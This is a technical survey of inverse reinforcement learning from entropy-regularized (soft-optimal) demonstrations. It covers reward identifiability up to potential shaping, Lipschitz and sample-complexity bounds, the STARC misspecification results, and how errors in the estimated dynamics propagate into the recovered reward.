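# Stability and sample complexity of recovering rewards from entropy-regularized demonstrations

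## Soft-optimal behavior and the rewards that fit it

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward from a record of its behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, someone specifies the reward and an algorithm looks for behavior that earns a lot of it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the inverse problem back to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer of optimal control could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost. People usually want the reward, and not just a copy of the behavior, because it lets them predict what the agent would do after the environment changes.

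Recovering a reward from behavior is difficult because many rewards fit the same behavior. If the agent only maximizes reward, a constant reward makes every policy optimal and so explains any data. If the agent also values randomness in its choices, its reward is much easier to infer, because its action probabilities reflect how much better one action is than another. Some ambiguity remains, but it has an exact and fairly simple form.

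### The decision problem and the data

A Markov decision process consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition law P, a reward r and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In state s the agent picks an action a, receives r(s,a) and moves to state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). A reward t steps ahead is discounted by γᵗ, so the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks. A policy π assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action in each state. For any function f of the state, Pf(s,a) denotes the expected value of f at the next state. S and A are finite here, though several of the results below extend to continuous states.

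Demonstrations are sequences of states and actions produced by an expert, the agent whose reward the learner wants to recover. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume n independent trajectories of fixed length, while Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, use one long chain of N state-action pairs, in which neighboring pairs are correlated. Cao and colleagues assume a single infinite trajectory. If every state recurs infinitely often, the share of visits to s at which the expert chose a converges to π(a|s), and the observed frequencies of next states converge to P. With unlimited data, the learner therefore knows π and P exactly, and only the algebraic problem of recovering r from them remains.

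### The entropy bonus

The entropy of the policy in state s is H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s). It is zero when the agent always takes the same action and reaches its maximum, log|A|, when all actions are equally likely. A soft-optimal policy maximizes

E Σₜ γᵗ [ r(sₜ,aₜ) + λ H(π(·|sₜ)) ],

where the temperature λ > 0 is the weight on entropy. Write V(s) for the best attainable value of this sum from state s, and Q(s,a) for the value of taking a first and behaving optimally afterwards. In each state the agent then faces a small problem: choose probabilities q that maximize Σₐ qₐQ(s,a) + λH(q). Setting the derivative to zero, subject to the probabilities summing to one, gives qₐ proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ). Substituting that back gives the soft Bellman equations and the softmax policy:

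Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γPV(s,a)

V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ)

The log-sum-exp in the second line is a smoothed maximum that exceeds the true maximum by at most λ log|A|. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves for λ = 1 that its value changes by no more than the largest change in its inputs. One round of updating Q through these equations therefore shrinks the gap between any two candidate solutions by a factor γ, so there is exactly one solution and one soft-optimal policy.

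Suppose a state has two actions and the first has a Q-value higher by 1. The agent takes the better action about 73% of the time at λ = 1 and about 52% of the time at λ = 10. At λ = 0.1, it takes the worse action about once in 22,000 visits. Because λ log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) equals Q(s,a) − Q(s,b), action frequencies show how large the differences in Q are, while a plain maximizer's choices show only which action has the highest Q-value.

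Multiplying r and λ by the same constant leaves π unchanged, so the scale of the reward cannot be separated from the temperature using behavior alone. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, therefore set λ to 1. They also treat γ as known, since finding it from choices requires further assumptions. Belomestny and colleagues likewise take λ and γ as given. Economists call the same model dynamic discrete choice. In their version, the agent maximizes exactly, but each action's payoff includes a random Gumbel shock that the analyst does not see. Kang shows that the two versions cannot be distinguished using data on states and actions.

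### Every compatible reward

Take the logarithm of the softmax policy and insert the definition of Q:

λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) = r(s,a) + γPV(s,a) − V(s).

Rearranging gives

r = λ log π + V − γPV.

Any reward that produces π must therefore have this form, with V its own soft value function. Conversely, for any function V of the state, the reward r defined by the formula produces π. For this r, r + γPV equals λ log π + V, so the log-sum-exp equals V(s) + λ log Σₐ π(a|s), which is V(s) because the probabilities sum to one. V is therefore the unique solution of the soft Bellman equations for r, and its softmax policy is π. Cao and colleagues prove this as their first theorem, for policies that give every action positive probability, using Jensen's inequality where the argument here uses the uniqueness of the solution.

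The feasible reward set, meaning all rewards under which the observed policy is soft-optimal, is thus an affine space consisting of λ log π plus any reward of the form V − γPV, where V has one free number per state. Different choices of V always give different rewards. If two choices gave the same reward, their difference D would satisfy D = γPD, so the largest absolute value of D would be at most γ times itself, which forces D to be zero. For example, with 10 states and 4 actions, a reward has 40 entries and a policy has 30 independent probabilities, which leaves 10 free numbers, one per state.

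Adding V − γPV to a reward is called potential shaping, and Cao and colleagues connect it to 1999 work by Ng and colleagues, who showed that such changes preserve optimal policies for ordinary maximizers too. For example, let γ = 0.9, and let V be 10 in one state B and 0 elsewhere. Shaping subtracts 9 from the reward for any action certain to lead into B and adds 10 to the reward for any action taken in B, which is worth 9 one step earlier. Over a whole trajectory the changes cancel except for the first term, so the expected discounted total from a starting state s rises by V(s) under every policy, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

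Letting the reward also depend on the next state adds a little more freedom. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that the softmax policy determines such a reward up to potential shaping and "S′-redistribution", which moves reward among the possible next states without changing its expected value. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the matching if-and-only-if statement for entropy-maximizing experts. S′-redistribution does not arise for rewards written as r(s,a), because they are already averaged over the next state.

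Setting V = 0 in the formula gives r = λ log π, a compatible reward that doesn't depend on P. Under any dynamics, an agent with this reward has a soft value of zero in every state, so it gains nothing by looking ahead and plays π. van der Laan and colleagues use this reward to compare policies. Switching from one compatible reward to another shifts every policy's value by the same amount, so λ log π gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, provided P and γ stay the same. However, a learner can use this reward to reproduce the expert perfectly without identifying what the expert was planning for, and an agent trained on it in a new environment would keep playing the old policy.

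### Distance between rewards

An entry-by-entry comparison of two rewards makes little sense if behavior cannot separate them. The quotient distance is the smallest distance that remains after shaping:

d(r, r′) = min over V of ‖r − r′ + V − γPV‖.

The quotient distance is zero exactly when r and r′ have the same soft-optimal policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the Euclidean norm. The minimum is then an ordinary least-squares problem, and the distance is the length of the projection of r − r′ onto the directions perpendicular to all shaping terms. In a process with a single state, shaping can only add the same constant to every action's reward. The rewards (3, 1) and (1, 0) differ by (2, 1), a Euclidean distance of about 2.24. Subtracting the best constant, 1.5, leaves (0.5,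 −0.5), so the quotient distance is about 0.71. In the maximum norm it is 0.5, so two bounds on the quotient distance are comparable only if they use the same norm. The distance also depends on P, which determines the shaping directions.

### What an estimator can aim at

Recovering the reward can mean recovering any of three objects. The most complete is the whole feasible set. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) defines it for an ordinary expert as all rewards that make the expert's policy optimal; for a soft-optimal expert it is the affine space above. A learner can estimate this set by putting estimates of π and P into the formula. The usual way to compare the estimated and true sets is the Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from any point in either set to the other set. Two affine spaces that are not parallel get arbitrarily far apart, so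 if an error in the estimated dynamics tilts the shaping directions at all, the Hausdorff distance is infinite unless the analyst also caps the size of the rewards.

A more modest aim is to recover one representative, a single reward picked from the feasible set by a stated rule (a normalization). Belomestny and colleagues pick the compatible reward with the smallest mean square over the states and actions that the expert visits. Van der Laan and colleagues fix the average reward in each state under some reference policy, which covers the common convention that one reference action earns zero. The target is then a single function, so ordinary distances can measure the error. But the rule is a convention, so the representative equals the expert's true reward only if the true reward satisfies the rule. Belomestny and colleagues state that their criterion selects a member of the class without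 removing the ambiguity. When P is known, an error bound for a representative also bounds the quotient distance. For the least-squares representative, the error equals the quotient distance if both use the same weighting of states and actions.

The learner can instead assume a model such as r(s,a) = ⟨θ, φ(s,a)⟩, a weighted sum of known features φ, and estimate the weights θ. This can remove much of the ambiguity, since shaping leaves the reward ambiguous only where some V − γPV is itself a combination of the features. Some weights are usually still harder to estimate than others, so Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) measure the error in θ with a matrix that counts errors more heavily in directions where the fit to the data changes quickly. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case: if the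 fit has zero curvature along some direction in a given environment, no number of demonstrations from that environment will determine the reward along that direction.

### What counts as a sample

Sample complexity is the number of samples a method needs to reach a given accuracy, but "samples" can refer to quite different things in the literature. One is expert demonstrations, which are often scarce. Villin and colleagues give the example of a robotics lab that can easily change an object's mass or friction but needs a skilled operator for each new demonstration.

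The learner also needs samples of the environment to learn about P. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the learner has a generative model, a simulator that returns a next state for any state and action, and the algorithm chooses which pairs to query and when to stop. Each sample also includes an action used to estimate the expert's policy, so one sample count covers both kinds of data. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) uses two data sets, one from the expert and another from a separate behavior policy.

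The third is the number of optimization steps, a measure of computing time. The algorithm in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2024 paper takes on the order of K²/ε² steps to find a reward under which all K experts are within ε of optimal, assuming a solver for the forward problem. This 1/ε² counts iterations, so it isn't comparable to a 1/ε² that counts demonstrations.

Most finite-sample results are PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantees: given at least a stated number of samples, the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The required number grows as ε or δ shrinks, and usually also with the number of states and the effective horizon. The minimax rate is the speed at which the worst-case error of the best possible estimator falls as data accumulate, which shows whether a better method could need fewer samples. The worst case is taken over a stated class of problems,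 and a narrower class can have a faster rate. Rates may be given for the error or for its square, and an error of order 1/√n is the same result as a squared error of order 1/n.

Lipschitz continuity connects these statistical statements to the algebra. A map is Lipschitz with constant L if changing its input by some amount changes its output by at most L times that amount. If the map from policy to reward has this property, estimating the policy to within ε/L is enough to recover the reward to within ε.

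## How an error in the estimated policy changes the recovered reward

Suppose the learner knows the transition law P exactly but has only an estimate of the expert's policy. Whether a small policy error guarantees a small reward error depends on how the two errors are measured. A small error in the policy's log-probabilities does, with Lipschitz constant λ at every horizon. A small error in the probabilities themselves does only if no action is too rare, and the Lipschitz constant can be very large. If all rewards are rescaled to a common size before they are compared, a small policy error does not guarantee a small reward error.

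Unless stated otherwise, ‖·‖ below is the maximum norm (the largest absolute value over all states and actions), and d is the quotient distance in that norm.

### Policy errors in log-probabilities

Take two policies π₁ and π₂ that give every action positive probability, and any two rewards r₁ and r₂ that fit them. Each reward equals λ log π + V − γPV for its own V, so

r₁ − r₂ = λ(log π₁ − log π₂) + (V₁ − V₂) − γP(V₁ − V₂).

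The last two terms are potential shaping, which the quotient distance ignores. Therefore

d(r₁, r₂) ≤ λ‖log π₁ − log π₂‖.

If λ = 2 and the learner estimates every log-probability to within 0.1, it recovers the reward to within 0.2, up to shaping. The bound doesn't depend on the discount factor or the number of states. Its constant λ can't be lowered, as a process with one state and two equally likely actions shows. Raising one log-probability by a small amount x lowers the other by about x, and the quotient distance between the rewards recovered before and after the change is about λx.

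The reward error can again depend on the horizon, 1/(1−γ), when the learner has to report a single reward. Suppose the normalization gives a reference action a₀ zero reward in every state. Then V must satisfy V(s) = γPV(s,a₀) − λ log π(a₀|s), and an error of ε in the log-probabilities can build up to λε/(1−γ) in V. Adding the errors from V and λ log π gives a reward error of at most 2λε/(1−γ), which is 20λε at γ = 0.9. If the learner reports λ log π itself as the reward, the error is at most λε.

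For the opposite direction, from reward to policy, change every entry of the reward by at most ε. The total reward under any policy then changes by at most ε/(1−γ), so Q and V each change by at most that much. Since log π = (Q − V)/λ, the two changes can at worst add up. Shaping doesn't affect the policy, so one can first shape the two rewards to be as close as possible, which gives

‖log π₁ − log π₂‖ ≤ 2/(λ(1−γ)) · d(r₁, r₂).

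This constant is also essentially the best possible. Suppose a state s has two actions, a leading to state G and b leading to state B, and the agent never leaves G or B. Suppose also that the reward for a and all rewards in G increase by ε, while the reward for b and all rewards in B decrease by ε. Then Q(s,a) rises by ε/(1−γ) and Q(s,b) falls by the same amount. If b is much better than a both before and after the change, V(s) falls almost as much as Q(s,b), so log π(a|s) rises by nearly 2ε/(λ(1−γ)). No shaping term can make all of these reward changes smaller than ε in magnitude, so the quotient distance between the old and new rewards is exactly ε.

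Without the entropy bonus, the map from reward to policy isn't continuous. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) shows that the optimal Q-values are still Lipschitz in the reward, with constant 1/(1−γ), but that the optimal policy jumps wherever two actions tie for best. The proof raises the Q-value of one tied action by ε, then solves the Bellman equation backwards for a reward that produces the new Q-values. This reward differs from the original by at most (1+γ)ε. However small ε is, the raised action becomes the only optimal one. An agent that used to pick a different tied action switches completely. An agent that splits ties evenly among m actions moves by (m−1)/m in total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute changes in probability), which is at least one half.

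Xu also proves that the policy is continuous at rewards where the optimal action is unique and stays unique for all nearby rewards. With finitely many states and actions, the policy at such rewards doesn't change at all when the reward changes slightly, so an observer learns nothing about the size of the reward differences. According to Xu, entropy regularization restores Lipschitz continuity. That agrees with the constant 2/(λ(1−γ)), which is finite for every positive λ and grows without limit as λ goes to zero.

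### Policy errors in probabilities

Demonstrations give the learner action frequencies, which estimate probabilities and not their logarithms. Between α and 1 the slope of the logarithm is at most 1/α. If both policies give every action at least probability α, the first bound above becomes

d(r₁, r₂) ≤ (λ/α)‖π₁ − π₂‖.

The bound must depend on the probability floor α. In a single state where one action has probability α, a small change x in that probability changes its logarithm by about x/α and the reward by about λx/(2α) in quotient distance, so the bound is within a factor of two of a change that can occur. The set of all policies with positive probabilities has no such floor, so the map from policies to rewards has no Lipschitz constant there. The forward map, from rewards to policies, doesn't need a floor. Belomestny and colleagues note that the softmax is 1/(2λ)-Lipschitz, so a reward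 change of size d changes any action probability by at most d/(2λ(1−γ)).

How low can the floor be? Suppose the largest and smallest values of the reward differ by at most R. The agent can earn at most the highest reward plus the maximum entropy bonus, λ log|A|, at every step. By acting uniformly at random, it earns at least the lowest reward plus that same bonus. The bonus cancels, so the soft values of any two states differ by at most R/(1−γ), and the Q-values of two actions in the same state differ by at most R + γR/(1−γ), which is again R/(1−γ). The softmax formula then gives

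π(a|s) = 1 / Σ_b exp((Q(s,b) − Q(s,a))/λ) ≥ exp(−R/(λ(1−γ))) / |A|.

Belomestny and colleagues instead assume directly that the Q-values in each state differ by at most Γ, which gives the slightly higher floor 1/(1 + (|A|−1)exp(Γ/λ)).

With the first floor, the Lipschitz constant can reach λ|A|exp(R/(λ(1−γ))). The effective horizon sits in the exponent, and so does the inverse of the temperature. For four actions, R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the numbers are:

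| Temperature λ | Probability floor | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.23 | 442 |
| 10 | 0.092 | 109 |
| 1 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 88,000 |
| 0.1 | 9 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 1 × 10⁴³ |

Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero shows that the constant is smallest at λ = R/(1−γ) (λ = 10 in the table), where it equals e|A|R/(1−γ). Above this temperature, the entropy bonus outweighs the reward and all policies are close to uniform. A given difference in reward then changes the probabilities only by order 1/λ, so recovering the reward requires dividing by a small number, which magnifies errors in the estimated policy. Below this temperature, the worse actions become so rare that their log-probabilities are extremely sensitive to such errors, and the constant diverges as λ goes to zero.

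These constants describe a worst case, in which one action leads to the highest reward forever and another leads to the lowest. If the agent's actions have no effect on the next state, the future terms cancel and the exponent is R/λ at any horizon. An expert that can undo a bad move within a few steps is much closer to this second case. The learner cannot choose λ, which is part of the expert's behavior, so the minimum at λ = R/(1−γ) only identifies which experts are easiest to learn from under this bound.

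### Counting visits in a two-action example

Let there be one state and two actions, with λ = 1. Both actions lead back to the same state, so the gap g between their rewards equals the gap between their Q-values, and the better action has probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−g)). The learner observes n visits and estimates the gap as log(p̂/(1−p̂)), where p̂ is the observed frequency of the better action. The standard deviation of p̂ is √(p(1−p)/n), and the slope of log(p/(1−p)) is 1/(p(1−p)), so for large n the estimated gap has a standard error of about 1/√(n·p(1−p)). A standard error of 0.1 therefore takes about 1/(0.01·p(1−p)) visits:

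| True gap | Probability of the worse action | Visits needed | Expected choices of the worse action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 510 | 137 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 15,000 | 101 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 2.2 million | 100 |

The last column explains the others. When the gap is large, the learner needs to see the worse action about 100 times, and nearly all of the other visits add no new information. These visits are all to one state. In a process with many states, the learner needs this many visits to each state where it wants the same accuracy, including states the expert seldom enters.

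The number of visits required grows in proportion to 1/(p(1−p)), much more slowly than the Lipschitz constant alone suggests. Multiplying the slope by 1/(2√n), the largest standard error any frequency can have, would give a requirement of about 12 billion visits at a gap of 10. The true figure is 2.2 million because the frequency of a rare event fluctuates less in absolute terms. A later section examines whether any other estimator would need fewer visits.

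The same example shows the effect of temperature. With the gap fixed at 1 and a target standard error of 0.1 again, the required number of visits is 100λ²(2 + exp(1/λ) + exp(−1/λ)). This is about 40,000 at λ = 10 and about 22,000 at λ = 0.1, with a minimum of about 230 at λ ≈ 0.42. This temperature differs from the one that minimizes the Lipschitz constant because the sampling noise also depends on λ.

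### Actions the learner never sees

The calculation breaks down if the worse action never appears in the data, because its observed frequency is then 0, the logarithm of that frequency is minus infinity, and the estimated gap is infinite. At a true gap of 10, this happens with probability 64% after 10,000 visits. The probability is positive for any finite number of visits, so the expected error of the unsmoothed estimate is always infinite.

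A common remedy is to add half a count to each action before computing frequencies. After 1,000 visits with no sighting of the worse action, the estimated gap is log(1000.5/0.5), or about 7.6. That value comes from the number of visits and the half count the learner chose to add. Experts with true gaps of 10, 20 and 50 would almost always produce the same data and therefore the same estimate. The data do support a lower bound on the gap, because the action's probability is below about 0.003 with 95% confidence, which puts the gap at about 5.8 or more. Smoothing is needed to keep the estimate finite, but it adds no information about how far the true gap exceeds this bound.

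Belomestny and colleagues build the smoothing into the estimator. They maximize the likelihood only over policies that give every action at least probability α, and they allow an additional penalty on the policy. In their neural-network version, the network outputs one score per action, and the procedure subtracts the lowest score, caps the results at Γ and applies the softmax. Every policy in this class gives each action a minimum probability that depends on Γ, λ and the number of actions. The learner has to choose Γ in advance. If the expert's Q-values spread more widely than Γ, the expert's policy may lie outside the class, and the mismatch adds an error that more data won't remove.

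### Averaging over the expert's own visits

The maximum norm gives an action that the expert takes once in 22,000 visits the same weight as one it takes every time. An alternative is to weight squared errors by how often they come up. If μ(s) is the long-run share of time the expert spends in state s, the expert-weighted norm is

‖f‖²_ρ = Σₛ μ(s) Σₐ π(a|s) f(s,a)².

In the two-action example, the squared standard error of the gap is 1/(n·p(1−p)). The expert-weighted norm, after removing the best shaping term, multiplies the squared gap error by p(1−p). These factors cancel, so the squared error in this norm is about 1/n for every gap. For example, 100 visits give a typical error of 0.1 whether the gap is 1 or 5.

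Theorem 4.5 of Belomestny and colleagues generalizes this. Their representative is λ log π with all shaping terms projected out in this norm. When P and the visit shares are known exactly, the learner applies the same orthogonal projection to λ log π̂, and this projection can't increase the size of the difference between the two. The reward error is therefore at most λ times the expert-weighted error in log-probabilities, with no factor for the horizon.

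It remains to bound the squared log error by something that maximum likelihood controls, namely the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expert's average value of log(π/π̂). For t = π/π̂, the proof compares t(log t)² with t log t − t + 1 and shows that the ratio is at most 2 for t below 1 and at most log t + 2 above it. Because π is at most 1 and π̂ is at least α, t never exceeds 1/α. Averaging over actions and states gives

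‖R̂ − R*‖²_ρ ≤ λ²(log(1/α) + 2) · K(π̂),

where R̂ and R* are the estimated and true representatives and K(π̂) is the divergence averaged over the expert's states. Only the estimated policy has to respect the floor in this step.

This bound depends on log(1/α) instead of the 1/α in the maximum-norm bound. With the floor from bounded rewards, log(1/α) = log|A| + R/(λ(1−γ)), which grows linearly in the horizon 1/(1−γ), whereas 1/α grows exponentially. In the table's example with λ = 1, log(1/α) + 2 is about 13.4, compared with a Lipschitz constant of 88,000 in the maximum-norm bound, although the two multiply different measures of policy error. The full theorem also bounds K(π̂) in terms of the amount of data, which adds more logarithms of 1/α and a rate that a later section covers.

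The improvement comes entirely from the choice of norm. Suppose the true gap between two actions is 10, the worse action never appears in 100 visits, and the learner adds half a count to each action. The estimated gap is then about 5.3, an error of 4.7. The expert-weighted error is only 0.03, because the expert almost never takes the action whose reward the learner got wrong. Converting from the expert-weighted norm back to the maximum norm multiplies the bound by up to one over the square root of the smallest visit probability, which undoes the improvement. The expert-weighted error is a sensible measure for estimating what the expert earns from its usual behavior, but it is of little use for a new environment in which a different policy would take the rare action often.

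### Rewards rescaled to a common size

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) find that arbitrarily small changes to the observed policy can make the inferred reward almost as wrong as possible, even when the expert is soft-optimal. This appears to contradict all the results above.

Skalse and Abate use a distance called STARC, which differs from the quotient distance. To compute it, they replace each reward with the one of smallest Euclidean norm among all those that differ from it by potential shaping or S′-redistribution, and divide the result by its norm. The STARC distance is half the Euclidean distance between the two normalized rewards, so it lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 exactly when the two original rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 1 exactly when they rank them in opposite orders. If the normalized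 rewards are at right angles, so that the original rewards are unrelated, the distance is about 0.71. Skalse and Abate choose this metric because it gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss from optimizing one reward when the other is the true one, measured as a fraction of the range of attainable values.

Skalse and Abate describe a behavioral model as a function f from rewards to policies. The learner assumes f, while the data come from another function g. A δ-perturbation of f is a g that differs from f but gives a policy within δ of f's policy for every reward. They call f ε-robust to δ-perturbation if two conditions hold. First, for every δ-perturbation g whose policies f can also produce, any reward the learner could infer is within ε of the true one. Second, f never gives the same policy to two rewards more than ε apart. The main motivation is an expert who doesn't quite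 follow the assumed model, but they point out that a policy estimated from finitely many samples is a perturbation too.

Their Theorem 2 shows that, for any choice of distances, f is ε-robust to δ-perturbation if and only if rewards more than ε apart always lead to policies more than δ apart. Theorem 3 shows that, under the STARC distance between rewards, this condition fails for every ε below 1 and every positive δ. Theorem 3 assumes that f is continuous, that the set of candidate rewards contains every reward of Euclidean norm c for some positive c, and that the distance between policies is small whenever their Euclidean distance is small.

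The two-action example shows why. The first action has probability 0.5025 when the reward gap is 0.01 and 0.4975 when the gap is −0.01, so an estimate that is off by 0.005 can reverse which action the learner infers is better. Even placing a gap of 0.01 two standard errors from zero takes about 160,000 visits. In general, for any reward r that does not rank all policies equally, c·r and −c·r rank policies in opposite orders for every c > 0. Their STARC distance therefore stays at 1 as c shrinks, while both soft-optimal policies approach the uniform policy.

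Skalse and Abate don't find this example very troubling by itself, since few experts will have a reward so close to zero. But Theorem 3 shows that excluding rewards with a small raw norm isn't enough to fix the problem. In the two-action example, the rewards (5.005, 4.995) and (4.995, 5.005) have the same norm, about 7.07. Nearly all of that norm comes from a constant that shaping can remove, and the gap between the two actions is again only 0.01 for the first reward and −0.01 for the second.

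The two conclusions are compatible because one concerns absolute error and the other relative error. The quotient distance between the rewards with gaps 0.01 and −0.01 is 0.01, just as small as the Lipschitz bound says. STARC divides this small difference by the size of the rewards, which is equally small. For rewards r(s,a), let u₁ and u₂ be the versions of r₁ and r₂ with the smallest Euclidean norm after shaping. A standard inequality for normalized vectors, combined with the Lipschitz bound in the Euclidean norm ‖·‖₂, gives

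½ ‖u₁/‖u₁‖₂ − u₂/‖u₂‖₂‖₂ ≤ λ‖log π₁ − log π₂‖₂ / (‖u₁‖₂ + ‖u₂‖₂).

So a lower limit on the part of the reward that shaping can't remove also restores a Lipschitz guarantee for the rescaled distance. The exact characterization in Skalse and Abate has the same form. They show that, up to changes that preserve the ranking of policies, a soft-optimal model tolerates exactly those departures that amount to replacing each reward R with one close to it. The permitted distance is proportional to the norm of the smallest version of R.

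The learner can check this lower limit. The vector u is the projection of λ log π, so its length can be computed from the policy, and it is zero only if the policy is uniform. For any fixed expert with a non-uniform policy, the rescaled error still goes to zero as the estimates improve. Theorem 3 rules out a single accuracy δ that is good enough for all rewards. I think the case that motivated the theorem, a human who is not exactly soft-optimal, is more worrying, because more demonstrations don't reduce that error.

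The choice of distance depends on whether the reward's scale is meaningful. If the expert trades reward against entropy at a known λ, a tiny reward means that the expert hardly cares which action it takes, and optimizing a reward with the wrong sign loses very little in the expert's units. If λ is only a guess, those units are arbitrary. Skalse and Abate note that a wrong temperature causes no error under STARC, because it only multiplies the recovered reward by a positive constant. But a learner that assumes twice the true λ recovers twice the true reward, up to shaping, so its error under the quotient distance is as large as the true reward itself.

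## How an error in the estimated dynamics changes the recovered reward

The bounds so far assume that the learner knows P. In practice it usually has an estimate P̂ from observed transitions, and every reward it computes has the form λ log π̂ + V − γP̂V. An error in P̂ changes only the shaping terms, and the resulting reward error can be zero or several times the range of the true reward, depending on which V the learner uses.

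### The feasible set tilts

If the learner knows the policy π exactly, the true and estimated feasible sets both contain λ log π and extend from it in the directions V − γPV and V − γP̂V, respectively. A constant V gives the same direction under any dynamics, because its average over next states is the same constant. For other choices of V, the two directions differ by γ(P̂−P)V, which is usually nonzero and grows in proportion to V. The Hausdorff distance between uncapped feasible sets is therefore infinite, however accurate P̂ is, unless the two sets of directions coincide.

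Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) compare transition laws through principal angles, which measure how far one set of shaping directions is rotated from another. The same error in P can produce very different angles, depending on the true dynamics. In an example with two states and two actions, the actions have no effect on the next state, and the estimate is correct except that, for one action in state 1, the probability of staying there is 0.05 too low. If the true process jumps to a random state at every step, the largest angle is about 2° at both γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99. If the process never leaves its current state, the angle is about 15° at γ = 0.9 and 45° at γ = 0.99. If the state never changes, V − γPV is only (1−γ)V, so a small error in PV is large by comparison.

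Very different dynamics can also have identical shaping directions. When actions don't affect the next state, the shaping terms are exactly the functions of the state. An example in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compares two transition laws. The first leads to state 0 with probability 0.75 from everywhere, and the second with probability 0.25, except at one state-action pair, where the probability is 0.25 + β. At β = 0 the directions coincide, and a small positive β tilts them slightly. The tilt depends mostly on the error in P̂'s estimates of how transition probabilities differ between actions.

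### The error when both rewards use the same V

Pick any reward r in the true set and let V be its soft value function. The estimated set contains a reward r̂ built from the same V, and subtracting the two formulas gives, for every state and action,

|r̂ − r| ≤ λ|log π̂ − log π| + γ|(P̂−P)V|.

The first term is the policy error from the previous section. Adding a constant to V doesn't change the second term, so that term depends on V only through differences between states. If the total variation distance between P̂ and P is η, meaning that P̂ puts a fraction η of the probability on the wrong next states, the second term is at most γη times the gap between the largest and smallest values of V. For rewards with range R, that gap is at most R/(1−γ), so the error in the dynamics contributes at most γηR/(1−γ).

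An error of η = 0.05 is roughly one standard error after 100 visits to a state-action pair with two equally likely next states. With R = 1 and a V that spans its full range, it has these effects:

| Discount factor | Range of V | Reward error from η = 0.05 | η allowed for a reward error of 0.1 | Visits for a standard error that small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.011 | 2,000 |
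| 0.99 | 100 | 4.95 | 0.0010 | 245,000 |

At γ = 0.99, the error is almost five times the whole range of the true reward.

A small example attains these errors. From a start state, actions a and b each lead with equal probability to state G, which gives a reward of 1 per step forever, or state B, which gives 0 forever. Both actions have zero immediate reward, so the expert chooses each half the time. The learner knows the rewards for G, B and b but believes that a leads to G with probability 0.55. At γ = 0.9, this belief makes the expected discounted future reward 0.45 higher for a than for b. Because the expert chooses both equally often, the learner infers that a has an immediate reward of −0.45.

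The learner's knowledge of the other rewards fixes V here. Without that knowledge, the estimated set contains rewards closer to the true one. The closest is within 0.155 of the true reward everywhere. It lowers the payoff of G by 0.155 per step and raises that of B by the same amount, which shrinks the supposed advantage of a, and it splits the remaining discrepancy between a and b. The shared-V bound can therefore overstate the distance from the true reward to the estimated set, but it doesn't overstate the error of a learner who has other reasons to settle on that V.

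### The corresponding bound for an ordinary expert

Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, prove an error-propagation bound of the same form for an expert that maximizes reward without an entropy bonus. Every reward that makes such an expert optimal equals V − γPV minus a nonnegative penalty ζ on the actions the expert never takes. Keeping V and ζ fixed while replacing the policy and dynamics by estimates gives a reward r̂ in the estimated set with

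|r̂ − r| ≤ ζ·1{only π̂ plays the action} + γ|(P̂−P)V|.

The dynamics term is the same as for a soft-optimal expert. Metelli and colleagues bound both ζ and |V| by R_max/(1−γ) when rewards lie between −R_max and R_max.

Without entropy regularization, the policy error depends only on which actions the expert plays. When matching rewards from the true set to the estimated one, this error vanishes once the learner has identified one played action in each state. Matching from the estimated set to the true one requires identifying every played action. A mistake can add R_max/(1−γ) to the error at once. For a soft-optimal expert, the policy error shrinks gradually as the estimated log-probabilities improve. Entropy regularization does not reduce the error caused by a wrong P̂.

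A bound for each reward doesn't bound the Hausdorff distance, because V can be arbitrarily large. Capping the rewards solves this, but the partner reward r̂ may then exceed the cap even when r does not. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out this problem and modifies the construction. For ordinary experts, with rewards between −1 and 1 and a finite horizon, the modified construction bounds the Hausdorff distance by 2D/(1+D). Here D is the maximum, over states, actions and times, of the number of remaining steps multiplied by the sum of two errors. The first error is 1 if the estimate is wrong about whether the expert ever plays the action, and 0 otherwise. The second is the summed absolute error in the next-state probabilities.

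Pulling r̂ back towards a reward well inside the cap gives a bound for both kinds of expert. Suppose the cap is B in absolute value, the shared-V error is at most ε, and the estimated set contains a reward r₀ whose entries are all at most B − m in absolute value. Moving r̂ a fraction ε/(ε+m) of the way to r₀ brings it back under the cap, and every point on the way is still in the set. The resulting reward is within 2Bε/(ε+m) of r. For an ordinary expert, r₀ can always be the zero reward, and setting B = m = 1 gives the published form of the bound.

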